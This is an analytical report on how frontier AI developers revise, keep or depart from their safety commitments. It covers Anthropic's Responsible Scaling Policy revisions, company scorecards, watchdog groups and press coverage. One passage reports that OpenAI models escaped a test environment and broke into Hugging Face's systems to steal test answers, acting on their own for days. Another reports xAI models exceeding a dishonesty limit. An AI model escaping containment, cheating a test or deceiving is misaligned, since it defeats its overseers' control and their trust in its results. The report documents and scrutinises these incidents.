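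Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing safeguards. The Risk Reports also go further than system cards, because Anthropic must give an overall judgement of the risk and explain why the benefits justify that risk. They cover some models that the company uses only internally, including any that do large-scale autonomous research. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers could not properly assess the conclusions.

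### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic had amended the new policy four times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), published on 2 April, added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment required a pause. Version 3.2, dated 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

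Version 3.3, dated 26 May, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model would have crossed it by giving significant help to a capable team. Now the model has to substitute for world-leading specialists of whom only hundreds exist, which is a higher bar. But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far greater harm.

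Anthropic rewrote the AI research threshold twice. Under version 3.1, the threshold is crossed if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled in speed if developers achieve that gain in one year.

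The difficulty is choosing what to compare the speed of progress with. In version 3.1, Anthropic compared it with the rate it would expect without much help from AI. If progress would have slowed from a ninefold to a threefold gain a year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold, its speed would have doubled by that measure, because two years at the slower rate also give a ninefold gain. Yet nobody would see progress accelerating. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), of 8 July, rules this case out by requiring that progress also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period the company has observed without significant help from AI. This brings the definition closer to February's.

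Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this hard to define. The edits are consistent with that explanation, but the same definition also determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the two remaining commitments to delay can apply, so Anthropic can postpone all of these by changing one paragraph. Version 3.4 also guarantees the complete Risk Report to fewer employees. Anthropic had promised it to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises it to at least 200 people, with a lightly edited version for the rest.

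### Anthropic's argument and the objections to it

Anthropic gave its official reasons in an announcement. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, gave a longer personal account the same day (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He is married to Anthropic's president, and a commenter complained that few critics had mentioned his financial interest.

The argument begins with the claim that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards, Anthropic's restraint protects nobody. This is true, but the old policy already allowed for it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a clause from version 2 that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be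 adding little risk. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to pass a threshold, when the risk it adds may not be small. The premise therefore supports an exception to the rule, but Anthropic needed further reasons to remove the rule.

Anthropic also argues that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen. Williams and Freund object that a pause would be a credible sign of danger and could push governments and rivals to act.

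Karnofsky replies that a company may be unable to show that its model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous, a period he calls the "grey zone". He expects that if Anthropic paused during that period, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but doubts that anyone could define them in advance. This is a forecast about politics, and neither side has much evidence for its version.

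Anthropic and Karnofsky also describe the competition differently. In the policy, Anthropic calls it a collective action problem, in which every company would be safer if all held back but each would lose too much by doing so alone. Karnofsky thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, competitors will rarely meet the condition that they all have strong safeguards. He expects the commitments that depend on competitors to do little good or harm.

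Williams and Freund point out that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for binding rules. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes made the sharper complaint that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had dismissed the idea of a pause in earlier essays and so helped create the political climate that Anthropic now gave as its reason for the change.

Anthropic's third reason is that its thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not establish that a novice could use the models to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial ends. Karnofsky reports that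 nine months after the company activated its level 3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

This is good evidence against the idea that thresholds would produce clear alarms, but weaker evidence for dropping the pause. Since October 2024 the policy had required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far from a threshold. If it couldn't, it had to apply the stronger safeguards, as it did in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. Ambiguity becomes a serious problem only when the next set of safeguards is much more expensive.

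Anthropic believes that it is, and cites as proof of the difficulty RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible". But that statement is about SL5, and the standard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations is roughly SL4. The public case about protection against state-backed attackers in general depends mainly on Karnofsky's judgement. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic could be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or imposing security so strict that it would slow the company just as much.

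Karnofsky argues that people will assess risk more honestly if an unwelcome answer does not automatically stop their work. Anthropic's staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could do the company great damage. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

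His testimony is credible because he saw the pressure from the inside and describes a weakness of his own employer. But it equally supports a different remedy, letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to do this, and it is treating outside review as an experiment. Some of the pressure also remains under version 3.0, because calling a model highly capable can still trigger a review or a delay.

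Karnofsky does credit the old policy with what he calls a partial success. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, without a policy like it. That goal was difficult but achievable and required many departments to cooperate, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort. He thinks the Roadmap can motivate staff in the same way, since they will want to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public goal. Mowshowitz doubts that embarrassment will motivate them as strongly as the threat of having to stop.

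### How people reacted

TIME broke the story in an interview, reporting that Anthropic was dropping the central pledge of its safety policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told the magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and denied that this was a U-turn. Chris Painter, policy director of METR, who had read an early draft, told TIME that Anthropic was moving its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods of assessing risk could not keep up, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Painter liked the new reports, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

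The timing also raised suspicion. One day earlier, the US defence secretary had given Amodei until that Friday to relax Anthropic's restrictions on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic* cites a CNN report in which a source familiar with the matter denied any connection between the two events. Karnofsky's account supports the denial, since he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

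Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revised policy but grew more positive as they studied it. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the promise but use its exception, which would tempt it to argue that any added risk was small; or drop the promise openly and offer something else. They preferred the third option. They had never thought a pause likely, so they saw less of a loss than others did. They still feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

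Mowshowitz agreed that announcing the change in advance was better than breaking the rule later, and noted that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. But Mowshowitz objected that people had trusted the promise and acted on it, and that a company that breaks its word should face consequences even if it has a good reason. Mowshowitz would now call Anthropic's plans "intentions" rather than "commitments."

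Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a promise is bad in itself. He fears that companies will otherwise keep bad rules or avoid making ambitious ones. This is reasonable advice about a single rule, but the policy relied on embarrassment to make the company keep its word, and the company will face less embarrassment if observers treat every revision as a fresh start.

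### How binding the pause ever was

The criticism is fair only if Anthropic had promised to pause, and its own texts support both readings. In 2023 it wrote that following the policy "implies that we commit to pause", but another passage, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, says the safety levels only "implicitly" require this. The board could always amend the policy. The first version also had an exception for extreme emergencies, which version 2 broadened into the clause about rivals that lack equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this clause, which Anthropic had placed in a footnote, made all the commitments conditional in principle.

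Anthropic's staff often described the policy in firmer terms. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. He also pointed to an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger replied that the text had made the conditions clear, and that he had not claimed Anthropic would never change them. Habryka answered that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

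Habryka's principle goes too far, because it would rule out almost every company policy and many laws. A rule that a board can amend still binds until the board amends it, and amending it takes time and attracts attention. Karnofsky says this change took him a year of hard work. But Habryka is right that Anthropic benefited from the stronger impression. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that much of the 2023 text and many statements by staff had made the promise sound much more ironclad than it was. He called this poor judgement and accepted part of the blame.

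An earlier LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, argued that the policy did not strictly require Anthropic to pause and that the company probably would not. Others say that people chose jobs because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specific examples, so how much people relied on the promise remains uncertain.

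### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping the general promise, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and he said that no incident had prompted it (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

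The policy did not require any of this, but Anthropic had written in version 3.1 that it would consider pausing in other circumstances. The decision is evidence against the prediction that a company free to continue will always do so. It also fits poorly with Kaplan's remark in February, since Anthropic evidently now believes that a limited delay of its own can be worthwhile.

However, the delay was only six weeks, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and this delay is at best a borderline case.

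Amodei still considers a full halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This resembles its 2023 promise, but without a threshold, a test or a procedure for deciding. He also proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, which partly answers the complaint that Anthropic was not campaigning for binding rules.

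### Four tests for a legitimate revision

Outsiders can check whether a company gave notice, when it acted, what reasons it offered and what it put in place of the old promise, even though they cannot see its motives. A revision that does badly on all four is hard to distinguish from a breach. Version 3.0 does well on some of these counts.

Good notice means the public learns exactly what it is losing, preferably before the change takes effect. Anthropic published version 3.0 the day it took effect. Some staff had been able to follow discussion of such a change since January 2025, and selected outsiders saw drafts, but the public had no chance to object. Anthropic was candid overall, but not in its official announcement, which does not mention a pause even though Karnofsky calls the retreat from pausing the biggest change in the policy. Readers could learn of the retreat on the day of the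 release from his post or from TIME.

Timing here means how close a company was to having to act on its promise when it changed it. Anthropic revised its policy before reaching the thresholds that would have required security against state attackers, which is much better than waiting until a finished model had failed the test. It did admit that its models had "clearly approached" some thresholds. Its 2025 revisions look worse. Anthropic had redefined its safety levels in October 2024, but its changelog lists the decision to stop defining the next level in advance under 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Claude Opus 4. On 14 May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security has to stop, about a week before it first applied that standard, to Opus 4. xAI did worse still, because it dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty only after two of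 its models had exceeded it.

The stated reasons for a policy change should be specific enough for others to check, and should justify that particular change. Anthropic gave detailed reasons, including competition and some that embarrassed it. It makes a good case that the old policy needed to change, but it does not explain why it removed the duty to pause even in cases where it is the first to reach a dangerous level but has no clear lead. The evidence it cites about security applies to a stricter standard than the one it gave up.

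Compensating measures should address the same risk as the promise they replace. The Risk Reports and the Roadmap give outsiders more information, and Anthropic has met at least one of its new goals early. It had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says this was completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself. Publishing more information also does not prevent the release of a dangerous model. Williams and Freund expect that if Anthropic reported an unacceptable risk but released the model anyway, the report would cause much less alarm than a pause would.

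## How departures are detected and reported: audits, watchdog groups and the press

Outsiders usually detect a departure by comparing two documents the company has published. xAI set a limit on dishonesty and then reported a higher figure in a model card. OpenAI explained in its system card why it had not applied a safeguard. Of the five cases above, only the allegation about OpenAI's pledge of computing power relied on people inside the company, who talked to Fortune.

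This way of detecting departures favours companies that publish little. Nobody can find that a developer exceeded a numerical limit it never set, or check its promises against test results it keeps private. Studies that score companies on their commitments have the same weakness, because they also rely mostly on what companies disclose.

### Scoring companies against the White House commitments

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published a check of whether sixteen companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats or reports its models' limitations. A company got a point only if the researchers found a document of its own, published by the end of 2024, showing that it had done what the question asked. They ignored leaks and news reports, so each company's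 score depended on what it chose to publish.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

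Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because half of the companies make no models that generate audio or images and mostly got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, could show that they shared information about risks with the government.

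Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure can be right. No company got all three points for this commitment, so the other five got at most two points each, or ten of the 48 available (21%).

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not proof that they kept their other commitments. They also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect their model weights, since this could help a thief. Still, at least one company got each of the three security points, so the others could probably disclose more.

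The scoring can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that contradicted it, so an outright breach could leave a company's score unchanged. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

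Small differences between companies, such as OpenAI's one-question lead over Anthropic, mean little. Two researchers answered all the questions separately and agreed on 76% of them before they discussed the rest. Since about half of the answers were "yes", two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from vague commitments, which suggests that companies could also have read them in different ways.

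A year earlier, according to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. This method was simpler, relying on the companies' brief answers, but it led to broadly similar conclusions.

### Counting the missing frameworks

It is much easier to check whether a company published a safety framework at all. Twenty companies, including four that joined after the summit, have signed the Seoul commitments, which require them to publish one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, shows twelve companies with a framework and six without: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

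The other two companies, IBM and Samsung, are borderline cases. IBM has published a summary of how it governs AI in general, but the summary does not include a framework for severe risks. Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues count both as failures, so they report that eight of the twenty companies, including all three Chinese signatories, broke the commitment.

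The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test a week after the Paris summit. In a press release about its "Seoul Commitment Tracker", the group said that most of the original sixteen signatories had not kept every part of the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, although Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft. The number of companies that failed to keep the promise is therefore six, eight, or more than half of the original group, depending on whether the test is that a document exists, what its subject is, or what it contains.

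The departure is beyond reasonable dispute for the companies with no document, because they only had to publish a framework by a set date, and anyone can check whether they did. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. But counting documents cannot show whether the twelve published frameworks are any good, or whether the companies follow them.

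### Grading the promises themselves

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the quality of those twelve documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines how much risk it will accept. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

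The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. Known solutions therefore exist for most of the shortfall from 54%, since some competitor has already adopted each of these provisions.

These scores rate what companies promise and give almost no information about whether they keep their promises. A developer with a score of 10% may follow its short and vague policy perfectly. Stelling and colleagues also mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A study of frameworks alone would not reveal that. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, because other industries have had decades to develop these practices. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which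 came third with 24%.

The study helps explain why departures are hard to prove. Most of the frameworks use discretionary language for major steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without publishing a record of the changes or a justification.

The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For this fourth edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. They grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas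 they knew, deciding for themselves how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

The table below shows the three sets of scores side by side for companies that appear in at least one of them. The last column uses American letter grades, where an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Quality of framework, 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
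|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No framework | D− (0.88) |
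| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No framework | D− (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No framework | F (0.47) |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No framework | F (0.33) |

Google's scores of 77% and 20% are compatible. The White House commitments required fairly little, and Google could show that it had done most of it, but its safety framework lacks much of what a nuclear operator would have to document.

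The Future of Life Institute reports in its index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous levels. OpenAI's current framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had also backslid. Anthropic's main rivals had thus moved in the same direction as its February 2026 revision.

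These are all revisions, and the index does not establish that any of the four companies broke a pledge while it was in force. It also does not assess whether the companies gave notice of their revisions, when they made them or what reasons they gave, so the finding could include both a company that openly explained its change and one that quietly deleted a sentence.

The letter grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute's text gives it a C+ in one place and a C in another. OpenAI's drop from a C+ in the previous edition may not reflect worse conduct, because the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. It also acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

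The three scorecards are not independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence for that part of the index. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, whose general counsel publicly accused OpenAI of not following its plan for GPT-5.3-Codex. The grades may still be right, but agreement among watchdogs counts for less when the same few organisations supply both the evidence and the reviewers.

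### What an audit could add

Unlike these researchers, an auditor who can read internal records and question staff could establish whether Google tested its Deep Think update before launch, or how much computing power OpenAI gave its safety researchers.

Audits of whether companies follow their safety policies are rare. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero for internal audit. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtains an independent review of its safety evaluations. Outside experts do test some models before release, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers, and testing a model is different from checking whether the company followed its policy. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company. No other company disclosed how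 its outside tests and internal use were related.

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that calls on each company to have an outside party assess its safety practices and report to an independent committee of its board. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". If they do, those evaluators could detect departures that do not appear in public documents.

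The accord would be hard to break. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" have these controls. A company that never hires an assessor can still say it believes this. The companies used "will" only when promising to meet regularly about standards.

The value of an audit also depends on the rules the auditor applies. Gallagher argues that a company can write a policy so weak that the company will pass any audit, and contrasts AI with financial accounting, where companies do not write their own standards. An audit would not have stopped Anthropic from changing its policy either.

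### The watchdogs who read the documents

Without audits, detection depends on a few small groups that read long technical documents. The Midas Project runs a dashboard called Watchtower, which records changes to companies' safety policies and cases where the group believes a company has broken them. The group also asks companies for explanations, as it did with Google over Deep Think. It is also an advocacy group, and it makes mistakes, as with the figure for Grok 4.1 Thinking.

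AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, drew attention to xAI's breach of its honesty limit. The Future of Life Institute lists the project's last update as September 2025, the month after xAI set that limit. Because reporting depends so much on individuals, a fall in reported departures may only mean that one of them has moved on to other work.

Software can help detect departures. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 policy texts from twelve generative AI services twice a day since November 2025, and offers the results to researchers and journalists. It tracks the rules for using these products, so it could detect an unannounced edit to a usage policy. People still have to notice when a company's conduct no longer matches the text.

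### From the watchdog to the newspaper: GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over OpenAI's missing safeguards against misalignment shows how an allegation reaches the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and the first reports relied on the company's account. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it was taking "a precautionary approach" and using its most comprehensive cybersecurity protections so far.

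The Midas Project compared the system card with OpenAI's framework. As Gallagher notes, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. A reporter who has to cover a launch within hours is unlikely to find such a passage and check it against another long document.

Five days after the release, Nolan reported the group's allegation in Fortune. The story included responses from OpenAI and the California attorney general's office, which the watchdog could not easily have obtained by itself. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the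 law requires only that companies choose their own plan and be honest about it.

Fortune revised the story the same day. It moved OpenAI's statement of compliance higher up and changed the headline, which now begins with the company's denial. It also clarified that OpenAI had meant its note in the system card to explain wording the company considered ambiguous. Fortune did not say whether OpenAI had asked for these changes.

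The revised headline was fair to OpenAI, because no authority had found a violation and leaving out the company's denial can make an allegation look like a finding. But it also made the case look more evenly balanced than it was. The critics had the better argument on the text of the framework, and readers could not tell this from a headline that gave only the accusation and the denial.

Part of the difficulty is that the story combined the question of whether OpenAI had departed from its framework with the question of whether it had broken California's law, SB 53. A reader could largely judge the first from the table of required safeguards, but only the authorities could decide the second. The law made the story newsworthy because this might become the first test of SB 53, but it also allowed OpenAI to answer with a general statement about legal compliance. The story omitted OpenAI's own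 concession about its monitoring, which was the most useful fact for judging whether the company had departed from its framework.

When a company and its accusers disagree about what a commitment means, a report that gives only the accusation and the denial is accurate but not very informative. Readers also need the commitment's wording, the date the company first offered its interpretation, and whatever it has already admitted.

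In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quoted three experts who thought the models might have reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

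Nolan also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had defended itself by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident had reportedly worked on their own for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. The question is a strong one because OpenAI's old defence no longer seems available for these newer models. It does not prove that the defence was wrong in February, because GPT-5.3-Codex was earlier and less capable.

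OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models had met the Critical standard. A spokesperson promised a thorough review and a public technical report. Johnston acknowledged that the framework was open to interpretation, since it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and those used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough.

The follow-up made an error that shows how easily a commitment's legal status can be overlooked. Nolan described the framework as voluntary "rather than a legal requirement" and mentioned only European law as making such policies mandatory, but the February story had explained that California's law now bound OpenAI to follow its own framework.

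### How the press covers departures

Journalists can be more direct than Fortune was when the evidence is a number from the company itself. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, published in The Information, states xAI's breach as a fact in its headline and cites company documents and AI Lab Watch. The breach had been visible since xAI published the figure about five weeks earlier, but the story appeared in the week that California's governor signed SB 53, which gave people a reason to read about it.

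An exclusive gives the company more influence over the story. When TIME revealed that Anthropic was dropping its pause pledge, the company's chief scientist explained the decision in the same article. Readers learned of the change immediately and from someone who knew the reasons, but they read Anthropic's explanation before most critics had seen the new policy.

Scorecards lead to another kind of news story, because a ranking is easy to summarise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covered the Future of Life Institute's index and led with the weakened commitments. It reported the grades but warned that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. It also printed Mistral's reply that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

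By the time it appeared in Axios, one reviewer's criticism of Anthropic had become a group's verdict on the industry, although nothing had been invented. In the body of its report, the institute attributes to one reviewer the view that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The summary attributes the same criticism to "reviewers" and applies it to four companies, and Axios attributes it to "the panel".

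The article also left out the simplest charge against Mistral, that it had promised a safety framework at Seoul and never published one. Mistral's defence of open models does not address that charge. A missed deadline is news for a few days, but after that the company can go on missing it without anything new happening for the press to report.

Press coverage has consequences for a company only if readers act on it, and some of those readers are officials. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident. Their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) signed, cites news reports by Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware. The Reuters story, which helped inform this official inquiry, relied on unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had taken a week to notice what its agent was doing.

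These stories show the forms that coverage takes, but not how common each form is or whether the press is losing interest. Finding that out would require counting articles about similarly serious departures over several years. The count would also have to allow for the news value of a new law, which added to the interest in both the xAI and the Codex stories.

Some research has examined whether indices help campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an index that rates technology companies on users' rights. Kogen read internal documents from the organisation behind the index, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index had given social movements clear and newsworthy information. This suggests that scores are useful to people who already want to put pressure on companies, but it is weaker evidence that the companies then behave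 better.

### How companies responded to exposure

Companies have mostly responded to publicity with explanations, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did in the cases above. These explanations gave the public more information, but none included a commitment to apply a missing safeguard or restore a dropped promise.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. As evidence, he pointed out that more than half of them had taken part, after little interest at first. Tegmark has an obvious interest in the index's success, and filling in a questionnaire takes little effort. xAI, which had responded for earlier editions, did not respond this time, and its grade fell from a D to an F.

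After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI defended itself and also asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The request followed weeks of hostile coverage and the letter from the attorneys general, but it also followed a serious security failure, so it cannot be attributed to the press alone.

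xAI's record comes closest to showing a change in conduct. The two models that exceeded its honesty limit came out before The Information reported the breach at the end of September 2025, and the results xAI published in November were within the limit. Publicity may have contributed, but SB 53 became law in the same week as the report, and xAI may also have improved its training, so the timing doesn't establish the cause.

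Seven months later, xAI's new framework no longer contained the limit. Publicity can encourage this kind of revision, because a company with a precise rule is easier to embarrass than one with a vague rule or none. Groups that only list broken promises therefore risk punishing the developers that promised most. Scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's partly correct for this by giving poor grades to companies that have no framework.

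## How rival developers and staff respond

Rival developers can assess a safety framework better than most journalists can. They can criticise another company's departure from its commitments, imitate it or keep to their own standard. Employees have resigned and written open letters.

### Rivals' criticism of Grok 4

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether a card existed or would be released. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but at the Seoul summit it had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments.

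Two safety researchers at rival companies objected on X to xAI's Grok release. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, wrote that he had not wanted to comment on a competitor but that "it's not about competition". He called the affair "completely irresponsible" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*). Barak complained that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that outsiders could not tell whether xAI had done any safety training.

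Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. His reply contradicted Marks, who had written that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release, though Marks could know only that the company had published nothing.

Marks admitted that OpenAI and Google "have issues" too, since both had released models before their system cards were ready. But he said that, unlike xAI, they at least tested their models and documented the findings. He was therefore judging xAI by what other major developers did, and he did not mention what it had promised at Seoul. A rival can use that standard only against a company that does worse than the rest. If most developers stopped publishing system cards, Marks's argument would no longer hold, even though the promises to publish them would still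 stand.

xAI apologised for a separate scandal, in which an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler, and it adjusted Grok 4's instructions after finding similar problems there. In August it published its overdue safety framework and its first model card. The author of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* thought the framework would reduce risk very little, and noted that xAI had not replied to this criticism.

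After its rivals complained about missing documents, xAI supplied documents within about five weeks. The rivals' posts may have hastened this, but xAI was already three months late with the framework and journalists were asking about the card. xAI's new habit of publishing cards also exposed a breach, because the next cards contained figures showing that it had broken its own honesty limit.

### Clauses that tie one company's safeguards to another's

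Some frameworks state in advance how a developer may respond when a rival is less careful. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that this sentence drew criticism.

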